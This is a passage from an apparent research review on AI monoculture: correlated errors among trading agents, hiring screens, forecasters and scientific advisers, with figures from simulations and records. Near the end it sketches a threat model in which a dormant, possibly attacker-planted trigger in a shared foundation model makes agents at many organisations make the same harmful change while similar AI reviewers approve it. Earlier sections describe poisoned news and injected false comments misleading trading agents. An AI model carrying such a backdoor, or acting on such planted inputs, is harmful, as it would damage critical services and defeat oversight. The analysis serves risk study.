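Replacing a monopoly with countless tiny providers would add fewer than two independent advisers because ρ is large. If the providers' models had nothing in common (ρ = 0), the limit would be 2.5 for consumer chatbots but 16.7 for ten equal providers, and concentration would matter a great deal.

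The value of ρ comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026). They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remaining part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce this variance below 0.010, about 0.48 of the single-model figure. The data are real language model responses to invented scenarios.

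The value of *h* is not based on any such measurement. In other runs, Kohli varies it from 0.2 to 0.9, and the limit for consumer chatbots goes from 1.5 to 12. The figure of two advisers therefore depends on the guess that 40% of the variation in advice is specific to the client.

### Crowded shares and market-wide falls

Concentration among providers didn't make crashes worse in Kohli's tests, which measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the whole market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was no larger with a single provider than when agents' opinions were wholly independent. At the concentration of consumer chatbots, it was at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

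This is because opinions mostly move money between shares. If every agent comes to prefer Apple to Microsoft, they all buy one and sell the other, and the market as a whole hardly moves. A risk rule moves money out of shares altogether. Kohli also gave the same opinions to traditional automated advisers, which review each client once a month on different days. The worst market-wide falls caused by the AI agents were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by the traditional advisers.

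Shared opinions did affect individual stocks. When agents acted more strongly on their opinions, the most extreme five-day movements they caused in single stocks grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, while market-wide falls stayed about the same. Kohli concludes that concentration crowds agents into the same securities, as happened to the quantitative funds in 2007. The evidence on provider concentration itself is weaker. Switching to ten equal providers made no clear difference to movements in single stocks. Among agents that acted strongly on their opinions, it reduced the movements of stocks relative to one another by about 5%, while more personalized advice reduced them by 15%.

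Concentration mattered far more when only one provider's agents were faulty. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned news source might. The market fell by up to 1.05% if 80% of agents used that provider, 0.67% if 40% did, and 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. But with ten providers, more companies could be compromised, so failures may be more frequent as well as smaller. Diversity didn't help when the same false news reached every provider. The market fell by 1.22% with one dominant provider and 1.28% with ten equal ones.

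Kohli also replayed real price histories with imaginary agents added. Agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of 39.7%, by 8.6 percentage points. They would have made the 2008 low slightly less deep, because they sold early and began buying again before prices stopped falling.

### What predicted the losses

To find out what a monitor should watch, Kohli simulated 240 markets with randomly chosen features for five years each. Kohli used measurements from the first half of each run to predict the worst market-wide falls in the second half, fitting the predictions on 160 markets and testing them on the other 80. The hold-out R² is the share of the variation in these falls across the 80 test markets that a measure predicted. A value of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and a negative value is worse.

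| Measure | Hold-out R² |
|---|---|
| Provider concentration (HHI) | −0.01 |
| Correlation between agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Correlation between agents' opinions | 0.12 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Variability of agents' combined net trades | 0.35 |
| Kohli's fragility index | 0.56 |

Even the 0.12 for opinions is misleading, because markets with more similar opinions tended to have smaller falls. The fragility index instead uses the agents' net trades, meaning their purchases minus their sales:

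fragility index = price sensitivity × market volatility × √(variability of net trades) ÷ (1 − κ)

Price sensitivity is how far a trade of a given size moves prices, and κ is the strength of the chain reaction, as in the 1987 example. If the agents' net trades become four times as variable, the index doubles. Leaving out κ did not change the result, because chain reactions in these markets were weak.

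A monitor could compute this index without knowing which model any agent used. But its predictions were off by an average of 0.39 percentage points, a large error when the typical fall was 0.87%. Kohli tested it only in markets built on the same assumptions as the index, so nobody yet knows how well it would predict losses in a real market.

Those assumptions also help explain why provider concentration performed poorly in Kohli's simulation, where an agent's provider affects its opinions but not its risk rule. If a dominant provider supplied the rule along with the model, or if its model wrote similar rules for every client, concentration would synchronise agents' selling as well as their opinions. Whether either happens is probably the most important fact to establish before applying Kohli's results to a real market.

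### Which remedies worked

Kohli then changed one feature at a time while keeping the clients, price histories and opinions the same:

| Change | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | no clear effect |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | 6% larger |
| Random noise added to opinions | up to 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on agents' trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
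| Varied settings for the risk rules | 52% smaller |
| Spread trades, cap and varied settings together | 63% smaller |

Random noise made agents trade far more, and at its strongest it cost clients about 2.3 percentage points of risk-adjusted return a year. The combined remedy had no measurable cost and roughly halved the damage when the same false news reached every provider.

The best remedy depended on what triggered the selling. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying their settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while slower trading reduced them by only 19%. All the agents see the same volatility at the same time, however slowly they trade, but different settings make them respond differently. When every agent instead sold after a large loss, slower trading reduced the falls by 34%, while varied settings had no clear effect. Clients' losses already reach the limit at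 different times, and the main problem is the size of each sale.

The combined remedy reduced the falls by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. When trades were made to move prices much more during market stress, one of three simulated markets collapsed without the remedy, but all three survived with it. However, the simulation represents other investors only through the way prices respond to trades, so they can't buy cheap shares from the agents or sell ahead of them. Their behaviour could matter a lot, as market makers' behaviour did in 2007.

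### Computing correlation from private totals

Trading platforms won't share their clients' trades, but a supervisor can work out the average correlation from a single daily total. Each platform rescales every client's net trades to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then adds up the day's figures. The platforms combine their sums into one total, S.

If N clients trade independently, most purchases and sales cancel out, and S² averages N. If they all trade identically, nothing cancels and S² averages N². In general:

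average of S² = N + N(N − 1) × average correlation

effective number of agents = N² ÷ average of S²

If 100 clients have an average S² of 100, they behave like 100 independent agents. At 10,000, they behave like a single agent. At 5,000, they behave like two independent agents, and the average correlation between pairs of clients is about 0.49.

Secure aggregation keeps each platform's sum private. For example, pairs of platforms can agree on secret random numbers, which one adds to its sum and the other subtracts, so that they cancel out in the total. The system then adds a little noise so that nobody can tell whether any particular client is included. The supervisor knows how variable this noise is and can correct for it. In Kohli's tests with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the typical error was 0.2%. Hiding one client takes the same amount of noise however many clients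 there are, so the error shrinks as the number of clients grows.

The supervisor would still need a null model to account for agents that rightly sell on the same bad news. In Kohli's simulation, correlation between trades was also nearly useless for predicting falls. The fragility index requires the agents' net trades in dollars, which platforms can pool in the same way because they are also totals.

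### Why other models reach different conclusions

Three other studies give more weight to what agents have in common. They are the one by Ross and colleagues, a mathematical treatment by Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, and an earlier one by Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study allows agents to do:

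| Study | What agents can do | What makes them fail together | Would more providers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Trade 20 shares or hold cash | Automatic selling rules | Only if one provider fails |
| Ross and colleagues | Trade one asset | Similar responses to the same information | Probably not much |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Cause harm of any kind | A fault in a shared model, or deference under stress | Yes for the fault, no for deference |
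| Danielsson and Uthemann | Stay in the market or run | Speed and common information | Not tested |

In a market with only one asset, agents can't move their money into another, so any opinion they have in common moves the whole market. Ross and colleagues simulated such a market, in which language models traded alongside agents that bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information about the asset's value, the price stayed closer to that value as more of them took part. Every agent then received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower one. When language models made all the trades, the price ended up five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone.

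This shows how much damage shared false information can do, and it is consistent with Kohli's result for false news that reaches every provider. It doesn't show whether a mixture of providers would be safer, because all the language models in a run were the same. The evidence on that comes from the 64 scenarios, where more capable models responded more alike and sharing a provider made no clear difference, but only seven models were compared. Ross and colleagues also adjusted only for the gap between price and value, although the scenarios also varied in recent price trends and analysts' opinions. Two good traders might react to those in the same way, which would count as shared behaviour and make the ρ that Kohli borrowed too high as a measure of shared error.

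Nagaraj and Lee, who work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names, assume that a fault in a shared model harms every agent in the same direction. Suppose the fault has a 1% chance of occurring and costs each agent $100, while the agents' separate mistakes cost $2 each on average. The expected loss is $3 per agent. In the worst 5% of cases, the average loss approaches:

100 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05 + 2 = $22

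A larger group of agents averages out their separate mistakes but doesn't reduce the other $20, which comes from the shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. This conflicts with Kohli much less than it seems to, because the shared fault resembles Kohli's compromised provider, a case where diversity did help. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how likely such a fault is.

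They also prove that agents can fail together without sharing a model, if they defer to one another more under stress. Suppose each agent loses $2 from its own mistakes, plus a fraction of its peers' average loss. If that fraction is 0.2, the average loss is $2 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or $2.50. If it rises to 0.6 in a crisis, every agent's loss doubles to $5 at once, even if each runs on a different model.

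It is unknown whether agents become more deferential in a crisis. In calmer conditions, they seem to herd less than people do. Nagaraj and Lee describe an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a trading game that finance professionals had played earlier. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when that was profitable, but still missed most of those opportunities. A firm's instructions may therefore affect herding as much as its choice of model.

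For Danielsson and Uthemann, the main danger is speed. Each investor in their model must decide whether to stay in the market or run, and a crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the system's resilience. AI investors always get out in time, while people succeed only with probability *p*. The system collapses if its resilience is below a threshold:

threshold = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Here *c* is the cost of staying, *b* is the benefit if there is no crisis, and μ is the share of investors that are AI. If c ÷ b is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 with only human investors and 0.4 when half are AI. A system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first case and collapse in the second.

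The number of providers doesn't appear in this formula, so a hundred different models would be as dangerous as one if they were equally fast. Danielsson and Uthemann argue separately that concentration is a concern because smaller banks will have to buy AI from a few suppliers. They expect AI to make ordinary days calmer and crises worse. Kohli's simulation also suggests that everyday price movements may not reveal the danger. Even with agents managing 15% of the market, annual volatility was 19.7%, compared with 19.5% without them.

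Firms could test how much a shared model matters by replacing it with separately trained ones and changing nothing else. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) proposes this test for insurers, whose own data and methods may turn the same model error into different losses. Researchers would compare predictions from the shared and separate models, using the same portfolios, storms and later calculations. If the insurers' errors were just as correlated when they used separate models, buying from more providers would do little to protect them.

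## What does shared error do to the people judged and to what society knows?

The damage from an error shared by trading agents shows up in prices, but no public statistic records the harm to individual applicants or borrowers when the agents judging them share an error. Shared error could also distort what a society believes if its forecasters and scientists take advice from similar models. Most of the evidence on how shared error affects the people judged comes from hiring, and much of it concerns algorithms older than today's AI agents.

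### A better tool that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* has five premises:

1. Firms compete for the same applicants. They hire in random order, and each takes the best person left on its list.
2. A firm can rank applicants with its own recruiters or with a more accurate algorithm.
3. Recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes, but every firm that uses the algorithm gets the same ranking.
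4. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is better, on average, than the second name. A fresh ranking is therefore worth more than the next name on an old one.
5. A firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

They prove from these that, however good the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm exists that both firms would choose, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

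Suppose two firms have one vacancy each, and one applicant is outstanding while the rest are ordinary. Recruiters put the outstanding applicant at the top of their list 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. A ranking that misses her puts her too low for either firm to reach. Each firm's chance of hiring her is:

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
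| **Firm uses recruiters** | 42% | 36% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 56% | 40% |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whether or not its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 42% when neither does. Two teams of recruiters judge her independently, so at least one spots her 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). Two copies of the algorithm make the same judgment, so they spot her only 80% of the time, no more often than one copy would.

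In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm's accuracy is between 75% and 84%. Below that range, a firm whose rival has the algorithm is better off keeping its recruiters. Above it, both firms gain from the algorithm.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three applicants, the firms' combined result is about 4% worse with the algorithm. In another with three firms and four applicants, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another it can help. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a hiring market with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets of that type. Small losses could still last a long time, because no sudden failure would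 draw attention to them.

### Measuring rejection everywhere

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the firms bear the loss. To measure the effect on applicants, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), proposed a formula for outcome homogenization:

outcome homogenization = share of people whom every firm rejects ÷ share expected if the firms decided independently

If three firms each reject 20% of applicants independently, 0.8% of applicants will be rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the observed share is 4%, the ratio of observed to expected is 5. A ratio of 1 means that shared rejections are no more common than independent decisions would produce, and three firms with identical decisions would have a ratio of 25 (20% ÷ 0.8%). Two firms with identical decisions and the same 20% rejection rate would have a ratio of only 5, so a monitor should compare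 ratios only between markets with similar rejection rates and the same number of firms.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues expected systems built from the same parts to fail the same people. They tested this by training models on credit and US census data for different tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job or health insurance. The ratio of observed shared failures to those expected if the models failed independently was usually higher for models trained on the same people's records than for models trained on separate samples. The ratio stayed near 1 when measured by racial group, even when it was clearly higher for individuals, so an audit that compares only groups could miss people whom every model fails.

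The results for foundation models were mixed. Among models trained to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, those built on a shared foundation model had a lower ratio than those trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that the foundation model's much broader data kept these models from learning quirks of the photographs. In tests on text, the ratio was highest when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small addition to it. How a firm adapts a foundation model may therefore matter as much as which one it uses.

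A high ratio doesn't prove injustice, because the formula would also count justified rejections as part of the excess. For example, every law firm should reject someone who hasn't passed the bar exam.

### Four million job applications

All of those tests used research data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of real hiring decisions from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

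The games measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. On average, 41.8% of applications received no recommendation, which the researchers count as a rejection because employers rarely considered those applicants further.

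Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. If rejections had been independent and every position had the average rejection rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates vary between positions. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rate, and the observed figure was higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

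One reason is that pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days. For most of a year, every employer that used pymetrics could judge a person on the same afternoon of bad play. Some employers shared a model, which guaranteed the same score, but few people in the data applied to two such employers.

For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues conclude that the excess may be specific to screening by a single provider.

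That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, so there were no strong or weak candidates for the companies to agree about. Real applicants differ, and even employers with nothing in common would tend to reject the same weak ones. Applicant quality has the same effect here as question difficulty in tests of language models. The researchers had no measure of quality and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

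The researchers also asked pymetrics to run its models on applicants who had never applied for the jobs in question, and obtained results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models, so nobody was rejected by all of them. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulation restricted each person to models that had also screened applicants like them, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

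The records also show that an average across employers can hide disparities at individual positions. US regulators may look into a hiring process if one group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants, which easily passes this test. But about 11% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race, so the true extent of the disparities is uncertain.

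A monitor therefore has to separate the positions to find discrimination by a particular employer, and use the same data to link applicants across employers and find people whom all of them reject. Market shares can't replace either analysis, because concentration and shared error don't always occur together.

The pymetrics models were small programs that scored games, not AI agents. Nobody has published comparable records for employers that screen applicants with language models, although the résumé test by Kim and colleagues suggests that such models would make similar mistakes.

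### The number of jobs stays the same

If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs and employers fill them all, 500 people miss out however the employers choose. Every screening algorithm can therefore reject the same person without unemployment rising. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model a large job market to find out who gains and who loses when employers share an algorithm.

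In the model, each applicant has the same true value to every firm, but firms see only an estimate of it, with some error. Under monoculture all firms share one estimate, and otherwise each firm makes its own. A firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that fills the jobs. It is lower under monoculture, because each applicant has only one estimate and so only one chance to clear it.

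Monoculture helps applicants in one respect. Those who get jobs are happier with them on average, because anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can take their favourite job. When firms make separate estimates, an applicant may qualify only at a firm they rank low.

However, firms hire better people when each makes its own estimate of applicants. An applicant needs only one firm to rate them highly enough, so their highest estimate decides whether they get a job. With enough firms, nearly everyone is overrated by at least one, and ranking people by their highest estimate puts them almost in order of true value, as long as very large errors are rare. Strong applicants are then almost certain to get a job. Under monoculture, a strong applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates gets no job, and a weaker applicant whom it overrates is hired instead.

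Extra applications don't help under monoculture, since they all receive the same estimate. They do help when the estimates are separate, which favours people who can afford to send more. Among students using an application form shared by many US colleges, those who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely as the others to have attended a private high school. In the pymetrics market, extra applications helped, but less than they would have with independent decisions.

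Hedden and Raghavan argue against the fear of exclusion by pointing out that the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants. If a single random ranking decides both hires, a given applicant gets no job in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm uses its own random ranking, the applicant gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. The chance is one in three either way. An applicant can also come second on every firm's list and still get no job, if each firm prefers someone different.

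They argue that the effect on discrimination depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm ranks some social group at the very bottom, a shared one is certain to shut a group out, while different algorithms might leave someone from each group with a job. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but several different ones could do so by chance. They add that a shared algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and correct, because there is only one ranking to examine.

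Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote both outcome homogenization studies, takes a different view of what people are owed. As Hedden and Raghavan describe it, Creel argues that people whom every algorithm screens out never had a real chance, and could reasonably object if a cheap alternative would spread rejections across more people. Creel's preferred alternative is for individual firms to add some randomness to their decisions. Hedden and Raghavan reply that reaching a human recruiter is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job.

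When the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture doesn't put more people out of work, but it can still keep the same people out of work each time. Two cities could each have 500 people without jobs this year and next, but in one city they might be the same 500 people both years. That city would probably be worse off, because long unemployment damages health and makes later employers less willing to hire. The three-applicant example covers only one round of hiring, so it can't show this difference.

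### Have models' errors reached human forecasters?

A mistaken forecast could affect everyone who relies on it, whereas a mistake about a job applicant affects one person. People can usually correct one another only if their mistakes differ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro tested whether errors that language models share had passed into human forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events.

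The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, though this figure is probably somewhat exaggerated. At that correlation, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters by the effective-number formula. All three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

The human crowd was much more accurate than the models. Spiro compared Brier scores, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.084 and the best model, Claude, scored 0.161, even though the models may have seen some of the answers in their training data. Excluding the questions whose answers the models probably knew left the average error correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

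For the main test, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts from February 2023 had moved slightly in the direction of the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But people also learn more as an event approaches, and the models' forecasts pointed towards the truth more often than not. Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

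change in crowd's forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

If the crowd had said 30% and the models 70%, the last term would move the crowd 0.9 percentage points towards the models. The 95% interval runs from 1.1 points away from the models to 2.9 points towards them, so the data are compatible with either no influence or a modest one. The crowd's forecasts also did not become more alike.

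This was a weak test. With 179 questions, Spiro had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and would have needed about 500 questions for an 80% chance. Metaculus users are skilled forecasters with a record to protect, and the site's crowd forecast is a median, so a minority of users copying a chatbot would hardly move it. The models in the study were released after February 2023, so nobody could have consulted them at the time. The test can therefore detect influence only if the early ChatGPT made mistakes similar to theirs.

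Spiro also compared people's errors with models' errors across five subjects, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT launched, people and models overestimated the likelihood of events in largely the same subjects (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. In technology, both people and models overestimated by 25 points before the launch, but people underestimated by eight points after it.

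Spiro infers that the models learned their biases from people, and that the greater danger is that AI will confirm old errors rather than introduce new ones. A forecaster who might have changed their mind after talking to a colleague could instead get the same mistake back from a machine that seems objective. This is plausible, but the data are too limited to support it. They cover five subjects, one with only eight questions after the launch, and a change as large as the one observed could easily arise by chance. The early match between people and models is also partly a result of how the events turned out, because both appear to have overestimated when few of the predicted events in a subject happen.

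### One adviser for many scientists

Scientists may be more exposed than forecasters, because a model can suggest which methods to use as well as what to believe. Critics fear this will narrow the range of methods scientists use. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to study when a narrower range would do harm.

They used an NK landscape, a model of problems whose parts depend on one another. A research strategy consists of N yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on K others. If K is 0, a team can settle each decision separately. If K is high, a change that helps one team can hurt another. A simple case has two decisions:

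| | Old animal test | New animal test |
|---|---|---|
| **Old software** | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **New software** | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A team that uses the old software and the old test gets a score of 0.6. Changing only one of them lowers the score, so a team that changes one thing at a time will never find the best strategy. It is stuck on a local peak, and another team that started somewhere else might do better.

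The simulation had 100 teams, 20 decisions and, in the main results, a K of 9. In each round, a team copied its most successful neighbour, tried changing one decision within its own expertise, or consulted an AI adviser. It kept a change only if its score improved. The adviser could help only with the ten decisions that suit computers, and it gave every team the same advice, to copy the best team's choices on those ten.

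This produced substantial early gains. Whether they lasted depended mainly on how separable the computer-related decisions were from the rest. When the two halves of the problem were nearly independent, teams that consulted the adviser in moderation ended up with better strategies than teams without AI. When the halves were more dependent on each other, the adviser made little difference at best, and heavy use left teams worse off.

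The losses had two causes. Teams that followed the same good advice settled on one strategy before anyone had found a better one. Other advice was useless because it suited a different team. In the two-decision example, the best team uses the new software and the new test. If the adviser covers only software, it will recommend the new software to the team with the old test. That team's score would fall to 0.4 if it switched, so it rejects the advice and wastes a round it could have used to explore.

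On average, the shared adviser reduced diversity by 25%, measured by the number of decisions on which two teams differed, added up over the whole run. Nearly all the simulated communities ended up agreeing on a single strategy with or without AI, so the adviser's effect was to make them agree sooner. Early agreement did the most harm when teams had broad expertise. Teams that could explore only five decisions by themselves kept a small benefit from the adviser, while those that could explore 15 often finished worse off despite a faster start.

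Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first adviser recommended the choices of a random team from the top tenth. This helped when the two halves of the problem were fully separate, but teams still got advice suited to other teams. The second adviser personalised its advice by finding the single computer-related change that would most improve each team's strategy. This helped across a much wider range of problems, and with light use it kept diversity as high as it was without AI, or slightly higher.

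Matching advice to the team seems to be the main reason. In a further test, the adviser again copied all ten choices from another team, but picked the team whose choices would work best for the team asking. That did much better than copying the best team. Personalised advice also worked better when people spent more of their own effort on the decisions the AI couldn't help with.

However, the personalised adviser had an unrealistic advantage because it had complete information about each team's methods and exactly how well any change would work. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse but showed the same pattern. Real advisers would have to guess at a team's methods and the effects of changes, and might also tell researchers what they already believe.

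Other simplifications may make AI look safer than it is. The simulated teams recognised bad advice at once and lost only a round, whereas real scientists might follow it for years. The simulation also had a single adviser, so it can't show whether several competing advisers would preserve more diversity. If their errors were as similar as those of Spiro's three forecasters, the benefit might be small.

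### Observed, simulated and argued

| Possible harm | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many employers reject the same people | Observed in one company's records | No measure of applicants' quality |
| Firms hire weaker people because they share a tool | Proved in mathematical models | Unknown how often real markets fit the assumptions |
| Human forecasts absorb models' errors | Tested and not detected | Small sample of expert forecasters |
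| Scientists settle too early on one approach | Simulated | Only one AI adviser, with artificial problems |
| AI confirms mistakes that people already make | Argued | No experiment comparing people with and without AI |

The evidence is strongest for repeated rejection, but even this evidence shows only that the same people fail screening, not that the screening was wrong or that those people stayed out of work.

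### Can more models make up for missing data?

One possible remedy is to train several models and let each firm use a different one. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied whether this can work when all the models have to learn from the same data. They found that the chance of every model misjudging the same person depends on where the error comes from.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants have an unusual background, and a developer draws 100 training examples at random. The chance that none of them has that background is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If so, every model may reject such applicants, because nothing in the data shows that they are qualified. Training 50 models instead of five wouldn't help. More data would:

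| Training examples | Chance that the group is missing |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 500 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems of this kind, every learning method needs more data to reduce the chance that all the models fail together. In the worst case, the amount needed grows in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance of such a failure, so the increase is moderate. In the example, every 100 extra data points cut the risk by almost two thirds.

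Other errors come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers that a model starts from. Training again on the same data with new random numbers can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for "replicable" methods, which nearly always give the same answer about a person when the random numbers stay the same and the data change. Mistakes then depend mostly on the random numbers, so new ones give the person a fresh chance:

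chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that one model is wrong about the person, which must be below one half, and ρ is how often the method's answer changes with the data. If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, the limit for five models is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of the data sets the developer might have drawn.

Replicable methods need a lot of data, so for most purposes Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of training each model on a separate part of the data. Each model may be a little less accurate, but the models are less likely to fail the same person. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on the same records tend to fail the same people.

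An employer could use the distinction to test its screening. If an applicant fails with one version of a model but passes with others trained from different random numbers, the rejection was partly luck, and a second model gives the applicant a real second chance. If the applicant fails with every version, the cause may be a gap in the data or a lack of qualifications, and only new information about similar people can show which. The proofs cover yes-or-no decisions by models trained separately, and Cohen and colleagues leave models that share a foundation model for later work.

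## Could dominant providers or one shared flaw cause a catastrophe?

Dominant providers or one shared flaw could in principle cause a catastrophe, but nobody has shown that any complete path to one is likely. A catastrophe here means harm to at least a whole country that people can't easily reverse. One flaw could hit many critical users at once. The owner of a dominant agent could gain control over what people buy, read and can access. People could also slowly lose influence over institutions that run on a few similar systems. There is evidence for some steps along each route, but the case for the full sequences still rests mostly on argument.

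### One flaw in many places

Suppose hospitals, banks and water companies all use agents running on the same foundation model to maintain their software. A disaster could unfold like this:

1. The model has a flaw, which may come from its training, a bad update or an attacker who has tampered with it.
2. The flaw has no visible effect until something rare triggers it, such as an unusual kind of file.
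3. The trigger reaches everyone at about the same time, and agents at hundreds of organisations make the same harmful change.
4. AI reviewers approve the change because they have the same blind spot.
5. The organisations can't restore their services quickly, because few of their staff still know how to run them without agents.

The rare trigger matters because wide use exposes ordinary flaws quickly, while a dormant flaw produces no faulty outputs to check until it is triggered. Suppose people checking the agents' work recognise an ordinary error only 5% of the time. After they check 100 faulty outputs, the chance that they have missed the error every time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

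Evidence supports some of the later steps. AI judges tend to favour answers from models similar to themselves, which makes mistaken approval more likely. The loss of human skills is more speculative. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, warns that human review of agents' work could become obsolete and that people's own abilities could decline. It proposes "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. For a hospital, the equivalent might be a team that regularly practises running the wards without the agents.

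This route depends on many critical users relying on the same model without an independent way to catch or undo its mistakes. How much the number of providers matters depends on whether their flaws are separate. Suppose each provider has a 2% chance per year of a serious flaw, which hits all of its customers:

| Market | Average share of users hit per year | Chance that everyone is hit in a year |
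|---|---|---|
| One provider | 2% | 2% |
| Ten equal providers with separate flaws | 2% | almost zero |
| Ten equal providers, with half of each one's risk coming from a flaw common to all | 2% | about 1% |

Splitting up the market doesn't change the average number of users hit by a failure. With ten providers, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is higher, at up to 18%, but if their flaws are separate, they almost never all fail together. If half of the risk comes from a common flaw, the chance that everyone is hit stays at about 1% no matter how many providers there are.

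Small, frequent failures are better than a rare total one if harm grows faster than the number of users affected. If one hospital in ten fails, the others can take its patients, but they can't if all ten fail at once. If harm grows with the square of the share of users affected, having ten providers with separate flaws instead of one would make failures about ten times as frequent, but each would do a hundredth of the damage, so the average harm would be roughly a tenth as large.

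### Can concentration make repair and inspection easier?

A dominant provider can repair a flaw everywhere at once. Suppose a flaw affects every model on the market. A single provider might fix it for everyone in one day, while ten providers that take between one and ten days would leave the average user exposed for 5.5 days. This speed helps with slow-acting flaws, but it helps little if the agents do their damage within an hour. The same update system could also send a bad update to every customer.

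Fewer models are also easier to inspect. Suppose a team of testers catches nine out of ten serious flaws when it has one model to test, but only half when it has to divide its time between ten. If each model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw before testing, the average share of users hit per year would be 0.2% with one model and 1% with ten. But the single model would have a 0.2% chance each year of hitting everyone, compared with almost none for ten models with separate flaws.

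Someone mainly worried about average losses might prefer one well-inspected model, while someone worried about total failure might prefer ten. Nobody knows how much better testers would inspect each model if there were fewer of them, and the comparison assumes that a dominant provider would give testers access.

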